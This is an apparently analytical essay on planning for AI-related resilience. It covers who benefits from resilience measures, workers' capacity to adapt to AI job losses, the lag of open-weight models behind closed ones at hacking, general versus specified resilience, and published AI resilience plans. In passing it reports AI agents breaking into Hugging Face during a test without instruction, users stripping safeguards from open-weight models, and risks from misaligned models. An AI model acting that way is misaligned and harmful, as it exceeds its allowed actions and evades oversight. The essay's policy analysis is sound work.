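Lebel and colleagues asked who decides which system to protect, against what, and for whom. They argued that the answer affects how well the whole society copes. If authorities have to explain their decisions and people can punish them for bad ones, groups that carry an unfair share of the risk can challenge those decisions. Protecting these groups also helps others, because it reduces conflict and because vulnerable people often look after kinds of ecological and social diversity that the majority undervalues.

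On the Great Barrier Reef, the park authority held 360 meetings and received more than 31,000 written submissions before it closed more of the park to fishing. Fishers could not veto the plan, but the authority moved some boundaries on its draft map to satisfy them. In Malinau, an Indonesian logging district, companies promised villagers payments and services but seldom delivered them. The district's officials came largely from local groups but moved to town once elected, and villagers had few ways to hold them to account.

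Public participation can still leave people out. The Goulburn-Broken Catchment, a farming region in Australia, had a participatory programme for dealing with salty soil, yet discussions of land use largely sidelined Aboriginal interests. Lebel and colleagues noted that a group may sometimes do better to stay out of a process that can't represent it properly. They were also somewhat surprised that none of their case studies reported on gender.

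The evidence that fair decisions make a society more resilient is thin. Lebel and colleagues relied on a handful of cases and acknowledged that resilience might instead make it easier for societies to govern themselves fairly. But people who carry a risk have a claim to be heard even if hearing them doesn't improve resilience. Lebel and colleagues held that trade-offs between social and environmental aims are political and "should not be left to experts".

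Including such people also has a practical benefit, because different groups have knowledge about risks that planners need. Matin, Forrester and Ensor (2018) reviewed 171 papers in *What is equitable resilience?* and concluded that a fair approach to resilience has to start from how people see their own position. In the invented benefits office, any claimant who needed a translator could have told the manager that no one on the staff spoke her language.

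Experts influence decisions even when others make them, because experts choose what to measure. Susan Cutter is an American geographer who has developed indexes of how vulnerable and resilient places are to disasters. In *Resilience to What?* (2016), she observed that researchers and policymakers from different communities give resilience different meanings, which affect how they measure it and use it in decisions. In her 2024 Rachel Carson Lecture, she argued that "what you can measure is what gets managed" and that nobody can put resilience into practice without settling "to what" and "for whom".

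*The Landscape of Disaster Resilience Indicators in the USA* (Cutter, 2015) compared ways of assessing community resilience and found that many measured access to health care by the number of physicians, which is easy to obtain. But a county may have plenty of doctors and still have residents who can't afford to see one. Hiring more doctors would improve the county's score without necessarily helping those residents.

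Fainstein (2014), in *Resilience and Justice*, goes further and argues that the language of resilience, with its complicated models, obscures conflict and hides who benefits from a policy. This can happen, as the benefits office's average of six service-days shows. But a model can also reveal a conflict, as Meerow and Newell's two maps do. A good test is whether someone who would lose from a plan could find that out by reading it.

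Time is a bigger problem for AI planning. In the cases that Lebel and colleagues studied, building trust took at least ten years and sometimes several decades, which they thought might be too slow to avoid crossing some thresholds. A ministry preparing for AI-assisted attacks can't wait that long. It could begin with organisations that people already trust, such as trade unions and patients' associations, and set a date to review any decisions it makes in a hurry.

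### Which workers could cope with losing their jobs

Researchers who study AI and work often rank occupations by "exposure", roughly the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. Well-paid professionals are among the most exposed, which might suggest that they need the most help. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) also measured how well people in each occupation could cope if they lost their jobs.

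Their index of "adaptive capacity" covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent of the American workforce. It has four parts:

- **Savings:** the money a typical worker could spend quickly, not counting a home, business or car, after subtracting unsecured debt such as credit card balances. Savings let people search for longer before they have to accept a job.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
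- **Local jobs:** how densely jobs of all kinds are packed into the areas where these workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

To combine such different things, Manning and Aguirre calculated how many standard deviations each occupation was above or below the average worker on each part. These are the z-scores in the formula, which gives the four parts equal weight:

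Capacity = (z_savings + z_skills + z_jobs − z_age) / 4

They then converted the result to a percentile, so a score of 14 for secretaries means the average secretary is better placed than only 14 percent of workers.

| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Information security analysts | 54% | 97 | 179,000 |
| Insurance claims clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
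| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Occupations with more exposure to AI also tend to have workers with more capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity. But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2 percent of the whole workforce, are in occupations with high exposure and capacity in the lowest quarter. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the Brookings Institution, reported that 86 percent of these workers are women.

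The 6.1 million people come from ten occupations, and more than two thirds of them are office clerks and secretaries. Translators and insurance claims clerks narrowly miss the cut-off at the 25th percentile. Raising it to just above the 30th would add about 1.3 million people. The total is therefore a fair indication of the size of the problem, but the cut-off would be a poor rule for deciding who qualifies for help.

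These workers live almost everywhere. They make up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of local employment in nine out of ten urban areas, so a programme for the worst-affected towns would miss most of them. Their share is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. It is low in San Jose, at 2.9 percent.

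Manning and Aguirre stress that they can't predict who will lose a job. They only have averages for occupations, and one secretary may have a large inheritance while another has debts. Their exposure figures also date from the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and AI can now do far more. A more serious limitation is that they had to rely on studies of job losses from times when people who lost one kind of work could usually look for another. If AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations at once, a marketing manager's transferable skills would be worth much less than her score indicates.

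In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of economy-wide job losses. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed ones. This gap has widened steadily, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

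The index rates older workforces as more vulnerable, while the gap in employment has appeared among the young. These findings can both be right, because Manning and Aguirre were estimating how much people would suffer after losing a job, not the harm to graduates who never get a first one. They did recognise that a setback early in a career can add up over a lifetime, and they tried versions of the index that also took account of workers under 25. Graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, because it requires a record of past work, and a plan that offers retraining only to laid-off clerks would exclude them too.

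### Who can use AI for defence

Access to AI for cyber defence can be just as uneven. When safety filters blocked Hugging Face's requests, it could switch to a substitute model because its staff work with such models every day. A rural clinic with one part-time technician probably couldn't have done the same. A clinic attacked by an ordinary criminal also can't count on the help that OpenAI offered Hugging Face afterwards.

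The clinic's experience is a reason to be careful with the argument that defenders will stay ahead because they have better AI than criminals do, although one incident doesn't show how many organisations are in the same position. The argument may hold for large technology companies but not for clinics. Better defences at the companies could even harm clinics if criminals moved on to easier targets. The national number of successful attacks might then fall while more patients had their appointments cancelled.

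### People outside the decision

The people who choose a specification usually answer to only some of the people it affects. A government answers mainly to its own citizens. If it makes the country's banks delay suspicious transfers, scammers may start calling people in countries where transfers still go through at once. The government could truthfully report a fall in fraud even if the worldwide total had not changed. Meerow and Newell ask about effects elsewhere, but officials have little reason to do so unless someone makes them.

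Children can't vote or join a union. If the 19 percent gap among young workers persists, today's schoolchildren have a lot at stake in how employers and governments respond. Parents and teachers can speak for them but have their own interests. A parent who works in an office may prefer a rule that protects existing staff, even though it could lead firms to hire fewer beginners.

Nobody can consult future generations, so they count only if someone includes them in the plan, which is easy to forget. Meerow and Newell put future generations on their list of questions, but as they point out, both of their Los Angeles scenarios considered only current residents, and the flood scenario used current estimates of risk. One modest way to respect people who don't exist yet is to keep their options open, for example by continuing to run some courses for human translators even while demand is low.

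Planners can't include everyone affected in a decision, but they can list the people who would pay or bear the remaining harm and say which of them had no part in it. Such a list would have made the hotels in Sri Lanka harder to defend.

### If the harm would fall on everyone

People who worry most about AI causing human extinction may object that asking "for whom" adds nothing when that is the disturbance, because everyone benefits from preventing it and dividing people into groups wastes time.

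The objection is right about the beneficiaries, as long as the measure protects either everyone or no one. Preventing the release of an AI system that would kill the whole population is such a measure, but a shelter protects only the people inside it. A bunker with room for 10,000 people might save the human species while almost everyone died, so a plan to "ensure humanity's survival" would need to specify whether "humanity" means the species or the people now alive.

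Even when a measure would save everyone, people differ in how much they gain and lose from it. Suppose that delaying a powerful AI system would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point but would also delay a new medicine. If we count only each person's own expected years of life, a ten-year-old with 70 years ahead gains about eight months from the lower risk. A patient with two years left gains about a week, and might have lived five years longer with the medicine. The patient may well support the delay for the sake of others, but she loses far more from it than the child does.

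Who decides matters even more here. A company that releases a dangerous system might take most of the profit if all goes well, while everybody shares the danger. Its directors could sincerely believe the risk is worth taking and still have no right to take it on behalf of people who never agreed to it. In this case, asking "for whom" helps settle who should be able to stop an unsafe system, although it doesn't help anyone improve the design.

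Harms that fall short of extinction rarely affect people equally, even when they reach everyone. In a long power cut, a household with solar panels and a well will be uncomfortable for a month, while a neighbour who depends on an electric oxygen machine may die on the first day. Engineers who think of the cut as affecting everyone equally will probably first repair the lines that serve the most homes, which may not include the neighbour's.

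Emergency measures against an extinction risk can also harm some countries more than others. In an emergency shutdown of the kind Gruetzemacher describes, countries without large stocks of food and medicine would cope worse than those with them, and would probably have little say in whether the shutdown happened.

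## Later periods, other scales and unforeseen shocks

A country with large food stocks would get through an emergency shutdown better than one without them, but only until the stocks ran out, and perhaps only if its neighbours weren't trying to buy food at the same time. Whether a system counts as resilient can therefore depend on the period and area considered, even when the protected system, the disturbance and the beneficiaries stay the same.

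### Resilient until when

In 2001 Carpenter and colleagues used iron axes to illustrate how a change that helps a society at first can later reduce its resilience. The axes let early farming societies clear more forest and grow more food, which probably helped them survive. Leaving fields fallow between crops kept the soil fertile while there was plenty of forest. Once forest cover fell past some threshold, fallowing could no longer restore the soil, and the society lost resilience. An observer a generation after the axes arrived would probably have praised them, but one several generations later might have blamed them for hunger.

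The period also determines which conditions a planner can treat as fixed. A hospital planning for next month can treat its number of radiologists as fixed. Over twenty years, that number is a slow variable, like the number of experienced clerks in the insurance office, and depends on whether anyone is still training new radiologists.

### Help from outside

Scale causes a similar problem. When drought hits a farming region, the state often sends food, fodder or money, and the region survives. Carpenter and colleagues pointed out that it survives only because of this outside help, and that the state's own resilience may be in doubt if many regions need help. In the Australian wool industry, for example, investors elsewhere paid for the first sheep and equipment, and governments later softened the effects of droughts. Carpenter and colleagues thought that a lasting industry could not have started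 without this support.

Depending on outside help is often sensible, since a region that prepared for every drought alone would have to keep enormous stocks it seldom used. But the help may not be available if many others need it at the same time.

Suppose a state has an emergency team that can rebuild the computer systems of two hospitals a week. Twenty hospitals each write a plan saying that, with the team's help, they will recover from a cyberattack within a week. Each plan would work if only that hospital were attacked. But if a flaw in shared software lets criminals into all twenty on the same night, the last hospital waits ten weeks. Checking the plans one at a time would not reveal this problem, so somebody at the state level has to compare their combined demand with the team's capacity.

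### Adaptation buffers

In AI planning, the period considered matters most for misuse, because an ability that only a few companies' models have today may soon be available to anyone. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner called this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which society can prepare for what criminals will soon be able to do.

The buffer exists because training the most advanced model gets more expensive over time, while reproducing a given level of ability gets cheaper, as happened with GPT-3. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A permanent ban on an ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, would therefore have to cover more and more people. Toner compared this to an imaginary world in which bomb-makers needed less uranium every year.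 Inspectors in that world would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous ability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner suggested using the time to help infrastructure operators rework their security, to build new models into defensive software, and to stockpile masks and develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs in case someone uses AI to make a pathogen. She stressed that she was not an expert in either field and offered these suggestions only as a sketch.

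Toner acknowledged limits to the idea. Several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also restricted the argument to misuse. A buffer gives little protection against a misaligned AI in the laboratory that built it, because the danger can begin before anyone else has the model.

### How long the buffer is now

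Most estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can often remove its safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as a closed model from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on these networks as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.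 It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

Later estimates of the hacking gap are similar. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at six to seven months but cautioned that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from November with a closed one from June and concludes that the gap is broadly unchanged.

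The gap in general ability differs from the gap in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's AI testing centre, found the model about four months behind on hacking but about six months behind overall. The research group Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models have been an average of four months behind in general ability since January. On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found the best of them 93 days behind on another general index. A planner worried about hacking should therefore use the hacking figures, even though the general ones are easier to find.

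All these estimates start from the day a closed model became public. As Raschka noted, developers may have had equally capable private models for some time before that. That would lengthen the buffer for defenders only if developers warned them or gave them early access.

If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind the best public models at hacking, anyone will be able to download one that matches the best public model of December 2026 between April and July 2027. A water company that installs urgent security updates within two weeks can fix many flaws before then. One that needs three years to replace the controllers in its pumping stations can't finish in time, and would do better to disconnect them from the internet first. Either company's claim to withstand "AI-assisted attacks" needs a date, because criminals will be able to afford different attacks a year later.

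Price matters as well as ability, because a criminal who pays about a dollar per attempt can afford to fail very often. AISI estimates that one full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

The events of October 2026 gave some idea of what happens when defenders have to hurry. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing more flaws. He may be right, but the reports also suggest that trained people were the scarce resource. A longer buffer would have eased that shortage only if somebody had used the time to train more people.

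### When protecting one system weakens another

Extending the buffer has drawbacks. If a government lets only a few approved companies use the most capable models, fewer criminals will have them, and infrastructure may be safer. But the government and those companies would have an ability that nobody else can match or easily inspect, which could weaken the public's control over them.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such restrictions tend to grow. To keep a dangerous capability from spreading, officials would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and control what researchers may publish, and they would need more power each time the technology got cheaper. Society would also be relying on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that made training cheap could leave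 it with no other defence prepared.

Kapoor and Narayanan give encryption as a precedent. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, because criminals could use encryption to hide from the police. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they might have helped the police against some criminals while exposing everyone's bank details to other criminals.

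The argument is much stronger against permanent restrictions than against short ones. It relies on a forecast that officials would keep asking for more power, and a legislature can make that less likely by giving a restriction an expiry date. Toner also opposes indefinite restriction but favours keeping new models private for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits might help in the short run. The main disagreement is with people who want to keep an ability scarce for decades. If a plan doesn't say how long its restrictions will last, readers can't tell which kind it proposes.

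Automation can protect an office from one disturbance while exposing it to another. Suppose a passport office has 40 clerks, who can each issue ten passports a day. On a normal day, 400 people apply and there is no queue, but in summer 800 apply and the queue grows by 400 a day. The office buys an AI system that can issue 1,000 passports a day and keeps only ten clerks. It can now handle the summer rush, but if the system fails on a normal day, the ten clerks issue 100 passports and the queue grows by 300.

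Whether this was a good trade depends on how long the system stays down. After five days the queue is 1,500, and the repaired system, which can issue 600 more than the daily demand, clears it in two and a half days. Most applicants would probably accept that in return for a summer without queues. After 60 working days, though, the queue is 18,000 and takes the repaired system another 30 days to clear, and many people have missed weddings and funerals abroad. The office could keep a few more clerks, or borrow them from another department that uses different software.

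### Specified and general resilience

The trade-offs so far involve foreseen disturbances. A more basic objection to the three questions is that the worst shock may be one nobody foresaw. For example, a town that has spent all its money on flood walls has none left to prepare for a heatwave.

Folke and colleagues (2010), in an essay reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, defined "specified resilience" as the resilience "of what, to what?", meaning that of a particular part of a system to a particular kind of shock. General resilience is the capacity to cope with disturbances of any kind, including completely new ones. They warned that managers who concentrate too much on specified resilience may make a system less resilient in other ways. For example, Europe had come to rely more on flying for international travel and paid less attention to trains and ships. When ash from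 an Icelandic volcano grounded passenger jets in 2010, the whole travel system proved fragile.

*General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012) describes the tsunami that followed an unusually strong earthquake off Japan in 2011. The tsunami was 14 metres high, but engineers had built the seawalls for a wave of at most 5.7 metres. The water came over the walls and shut down the backup diesel generators at nuclear power stations, because planners had chosen the generators' location on the assumption that the walls would hold. Making the backup generators depend on the seawalls was a bigger mistake than building the walls too low.

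That disaster was a larger version of something planners knew about, but others have no precedent. Carpenter and colleagues pointed out that nobody foresaw that a change in what farmers fed their animals would lead to mad cow disease. Even familiar disasters can be hard to predict from past records, because the sizes of floods, earthquakes and wildfires have fat tails, meaning that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The worst flood so far is therefore a poor guide to how bad the next record flood will be.

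AI planners have even less evidence to work from, because the record of serious AI incidents is short and the models keep changing. For example, people had predicted attacks by AI agents, but a plan that listed "criminals using AI" would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test, because nobody had told them to attack anyone.

### Highly optimized tolerance

Folke and colleagues supported their warning with the theory of highly optimized tolerance, which Jean Carlson and John Doyle had developed about ten years earlier. It concerns systems designed to perform as well as possible under uncertain events that the designer knows about. Carlson and Doyle's best-known example is a model forest on a grid. A spark lands on one square, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks usually land and arranges trees and gaps to save as much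 timber as possible on average. The resulting forest is dense and productive, and it copes very well with the usual sparks but badly with unusual ones or with small flaws in the design.

The reason is easier to see in a simpler forest, a strip of 100 plots with one fire a year. Each fire burns everything up to the nearest firebreak on each side. The manager can build only four firebreaks, which divide the strip into five blocks. If she spaces them evenly, each block has 20 plots and every fire burns 20.

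Then she looks at the records. A railway runs past the 30 western plots, and 90 percent of fires start there. She gets the lowest average loss by dividing the west into three blocks of 10 plots and the east into two blocks of 35:

(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 35) = 12.5 plots a year

This is a big improvement on 20. But suppose the railway closes and a campsite opens in the east. The table shows the average number of plots that burn in a year.

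| Where fires start | Evenly spaced firebreaks | Firebreaks fitted to the records |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in the west, as in the records | 20 | 12.5 |
| Anywhere, with equal chance | 20 | 27.5 |
| 90% in the east | 20 | 32.5 |

The fitted design works best for the fires in the records, but it does much worse than the other design when other fires occur. The manager could not see this weakness in the yearly figures, because the forest does better than it ever did as long as the railway runs.

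This proves that the danger exists in models of this kind, but not that it is common outside them. Folke and colleagues' claim that systems which become very robust to frequent disturbances "necessarily become fragile in relation to infrequent kinds" is too strong as a general rule. In the example, the east becomes more fragile because the number of firebreaks is fixed, so every extra one in the west has to come from the east. If the manager paid for a fifth firebreak and put it in the west, fires there would burn less and fires in the east would burn no more than before. Most real organisations are far from the best possible design. A hospital that has never tested its backups can become safer from ransomware with an afternoon's work, without becoming more fragile to anything else.

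The real cases only partly support the warning. European travel is a single case, and Folke and colleagues could pick it because they knew how it had ended. Passengers presumably chose planes mainly because flying was fast and cheap, so the case is better evidence of the danger of relying on one kind of transport than of over-preparing for a known shock. The seawalls fit the theory better, since confidence in them seems to have led planners to put the generators in a bad place.

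The theory is most useful as a reason to check how closely a system resembles the fitted forest. A hospital group with a fixed budget resembles it if the group moves money from paper records and spare staff into a single excellent defence against hackers, because it strengthens one protection by weakening others. This tradeoff doesn't arise if the group adds the defence while keeping the records and staff.

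### What general resilience consists of

Carpenter and colleagues said in 2012 that specific steps towards general resilience were difficult to define, so they listed nine conditions that support it. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | What it means | In a hospital that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Different parts can do the same job and respond differently to a shock | Staff can use paper forms as well as software |
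| Modularity | Trouble in one part doesn't spread | The pharmacy's computers still work when the laboratory's are infected |
| Openness | Help, goods and ideas can come in | Nearby hospitals have agreed to take patients |
| Reserves | There is something to rebuild from | Retired nurses remember working without the software |
| Feedbacks | People feel the effects of what they decide | Managers who choose a tool also deal with complaints about it |
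| Nestedness | Different levels can each act on problems of their own size | A ward can switch off a faulty tool without asking the ministry |
| Monitoring | People share regular, relevant figures | Every ward sees the tool's monthly error rate |
| Leadership | Someone can explain a problem and bring people together | A senior doctor knows whom to call |
| Trust | People have worked together before | Staff report their own mistakes |

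These are appealing because none of them depends on knowing what will go wrong, but they can conflict. A hospital that cuts its network links to other hospitals keeps out a computer worm but also stops receiving the records of patients they transfer. Carpenter and colleagues described the balance between modularity and openness as a research frontier, so a planner can't look up how much of each to have.

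### Why it is hard to measure and fund

A drill can show whether an ambulance service copes with a two-day outage, but no single drill can show that it would cope with every kind of shock. Carpenter and colleagues admitted that only a few case studies showed whether strategies for general resilience worked in the long run. They also asked how general such resilience is, since conditions that help with one class of problem may do little for another.

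Some researchers think measurement is the wrong thing to worry about. *Do not lose sight of resilience thinking*, a post on the Agriculture and Ecosystems Blog, treats indicators as signposts and argues that the real aim is to change how people understand a system and deal with surprise. It warns that a fixed list of metrics could make people lose sight of the whole. The warning is fair, since someone tracking soil phosphorus can overlook the condition of the lake. But this approach gives a finance ministry no way to tell whether the money it spent on resilience achieved anything. One reader reasonably asked in a comment how anyone could keep institutions committed to "that type of fuzzy agenda".

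General resilience is also a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Carpenter and colleagues accepted that the costs may sometimes be too high to justify spending more. Kapoor and Narayanan also see a political obstacle in the United States. Building resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, and putting the burden on the companies that create the risk is morally satisfying.

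### "Any shock" still needs a system and beneficiaries

Folke and colleagues define general resilience without specifying the kind of shock or the part of the system that might fail, but planners still have to specify the system. Carpenter and colleagues called it essential to fit policies to the particular system that people are managing. A hospital needs reserves of nurses and medicines, while a court needs reserves of judges. Planners trying to make "society" generally resilient would have to decide between them as soon as they had a budget.

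Planning for unspecified shocks still requires a decision about who benefits. A city can set up an emergency fund without saying what emergency it is for, but when a disaster comes, someone has to decide whether the money goes first to shopkeepers who have lost their stock or to tenants who can't pay their rent. If nobody has settled this beforehand, the better-organised group will probably get it. General resilience therefore relaxes only the question "to what". It makes "of what" and "for whom" more important, because there are fewer other commitments to hold a planner to.

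The tension appears in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, in which Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapt a country-level framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They write that resilience is always resilience to a given threat, but also that building resilience suits very complex problems because it "doesn't depend on enumerating failures" and lets people recover from surprises that nobody specified.

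Both statements can be true if a threat is a category rather than a list. A bank can prepare for "any event that makes our AI agents unusable for up to a week" without listing the hundreds of ways that could happen. Simons and colleagues do something similar when they limit their assessment to the risks of AI agents. However, the bank's plan doesn't cover surprises outside the category, such as agents that keep working but quietly approve bad loans. Broadening the category includes more surprises but makes it harder to test, and eventually the claim is just "resilient to AI" again.

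### Dividing the effort

Carpenter and colleagues left open how much general resilience a society needs and what it must give up to get it. The forest example suggests one approach, which is to accept a slightly larger loss in the expected case to avoid a much larger one in the other. The manager's third option does this by dividing the west into two blocks of 15 plots and the east into three of about 23. If fires keep starting by the railway, as expected, she loses an average of 15.8 plots a year instead of 12.5. If they move to the campsite, she loses 22.5 instead of 32.5.

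The design with the lowest average loss depends on how likely she thinks the change is. The design fitted to the records is best below a 25 percent chance, the compromise is best between 25 and about 62 percent, and even spacing is best above that. The more a planner doubts that the next ten years will resemble the last ten, the less closely the plan should follow the record. Ordinary power cuts have a long enough record to justify a specific plan, but the record of attacks by AI agents is short and changes every few months, so a plan built closely around the last incident will probably soon be out of date.

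The calculation can't settle everything, because it covers only shocks the manager foresaw, such as the possibility that fires would move east. She had no estimate for a beetle that kills the trees. Firebreaks wouldn't stop it wherever she put them, so she would need different species of tree, or savings.

Specific measures that also have other uses are a sensible place to start. Carpenter and colleagues noted that preparing for a particular extreme event sometimes adds to general resilience. The masks that Toner would stockpile against an engineered virus also work against a natural one, but a filter that recognises one chatbot's writing style is useless once scammers switch to another chatbot. If two measures protect about equally well against the expected threat, the planner should choose the one that would still be useful if that threat never came.

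After that, the planner can set aside a fixed share of the budget for reserves, training and monitoring without tying the spending to a named threat. The planner has to set this share in advance, because in any given year a known danger will look more urgent than an unknown one. Ten percent would be a guess, but it would be better than relying on whatever is left over, because someone can review it.

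A planner can also test part of general resilience with surprise disturbances. Every few months, an outsider could choose something a hospital ward relies on, such as its scheduling software, head nurse or telephones, and take it away for a morning without telling the staff beforehand what it will be. Somebody would have to stand by to restore it at once if a patient was in danger. The ward, the patients and the performance measure, perhaps waiting time for treatment, would stay the same each time. If waits get shorter over a series of different surprises, the ward is getting better at coping with disturbances it didn't plan for, at least those an outsider can think of and safely arrange.

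## How published AI resilience plans answer the three questions

A hospital ward that runs surprise drills has already decided what to protect, for whom, and how to judge the result. These decisions are much harder for AI resilience plans, which usually cover a country or a whole society. The plans published so far tend to be fairly clear about the disturbance and less clear about the system they protect. They give the least detail about who benefits and what would count as success.

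### What kind of documents they are

Only some of these documents are plans in the strict sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for governments and, by design, recommends no policies. Zaremba's essay of June 2026 announces what the OpenAI Foundation intends to fund. Gandhi and colleagues' Societal Capacity Assessment Framework measures how prepared a country is, and Simons and colleagues adapted it in August 2026 to companies that deploy AI agents.

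Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues that a country that copes well with AI accidents could gain more from AI than the country that develops it first. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread over decades, much as electricity did, and that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks because nobody can estimate those risks well. The nearest thing to a government plan is the work programme of AISI's Societal Resilience team.

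The table gives the most specific answers that each document offers.

| Document | System | Disturbance | Beneficiaries | Period | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | "Societal systems", with examples such as computer networks | Shocks and harms from AI, mostly types of attack | Society; communities differ in what they need | Before, during and after a shock | None set |
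| Zaremba | Health, critical systems, control of AI models, young people's development | Engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, misaligned models, effects of AI use on the young | Everyone, with some priority for poorly funded organisations | "A matter of years" | None set |
| Gandhi and colleagues | A country | Cyber, chemical and biological attacks that use AI | The country's residents | One point in time | Indicators, but no adequate level |
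| Simons and colleagues | Society, as one company affects it | Failures and misuse of AI agents | Customers and third parties | Near and medium term | 16 indicators of what a company discloses |
| Jackson | The net benefit a country or firm gets from AI | Frequent AI accidents, misuse and unrest | The country or firm as a whole | The long run | Benefits minus costs, in hypothetical scenarios |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Democratic institutions and technical defences | AI risks that nobody can yet estimate | Society | Decades | None set |
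| AISI | Power grids, telephone networks, financial markets, users of AI | Overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud, market instability | The British public, especially the young and vulnerable | Current and near-term AI | Indicators in development |

Leaving an answer open is sometimes reasonable. A review of evidence can leave the choice of beneficiaries to the governments that read it, because it doesn't allocate money. A funder does, so it has to choose who benefits, whether or not it publishes the choice.

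### Which system they protect

Bengio and colleagues' main definition describes a resilient society as one that can resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. They apply this to "societal systems", which could mean a school or the whole of Brazil, but their examples are much more specific. An organisation can resist an AI-assisted cyberattack by asking staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. It can absorb an attack by cutting off infected machines while backup equipment keeps critical work going, recover by restoring files from offline copies, and adapt by reporting the incident so that others learn from it. A hospital could turn this into a plan by deciding which of its work is critical.

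Unlike the main definition, the one in their glossary leaves out "resist". Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening makes a biological attack less likely but doesn't help anyone once an outbreak has begun, so it counts as resilience under the main definition but not under the glossary's. A government could therefore report more spending on resilience just by using the wider definition.

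They also give a good example of a system boundary drawn too narrowly. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An airport that defined its system as runways and terminals would have counted this as a quick recovery, but passengers would have cared more about a system that included road and rail.

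Zaremba uses "resilience" for four protected systems: people's health, the world's critical computer systems, human control over AI models, and the learning and relationships of young people. Separating them improves on an undivided "AI resilience" because specialists in each area can say what would help. The work on AI models differs from the rest because it changes or tests the AI rather than preparing society for it.

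A company can be resilient and still harm society, as Simons and colleagues illustrate with a tobacco company that can withstand recessions. They therefore ask how a company's decisions affect everyone else's ability to cope, rather than how well the company protects itself. Jackson instead wants firms to see resilience as a competitive advantage, so he aims to protect the net benefit that a firm or country gets from AI.

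### Which disturbances they prepare for

Deliberate attacks get the most detail, partly because people had already defined them. Gandhi and colleagues chose cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks for their first version because AI companies' own safety policies already had thresholds for them. They considered including loss of control over AI but decided nobody had yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. A framework that requires measurement may therefore leave out a serious risk because it is hard to define.

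Simons and colleagues extended the framework to AI agents and included an easily overlooked disturbance, which is that agents remove much of the friction from harmful projects. Such a project used to need many people, some of whom would object, make mistakes or work slowly. For example, a landlord who wanted to send unlawful eviction notices to 3,000 tenants would once have needed many clerks, any of whom might have called a lawyer.

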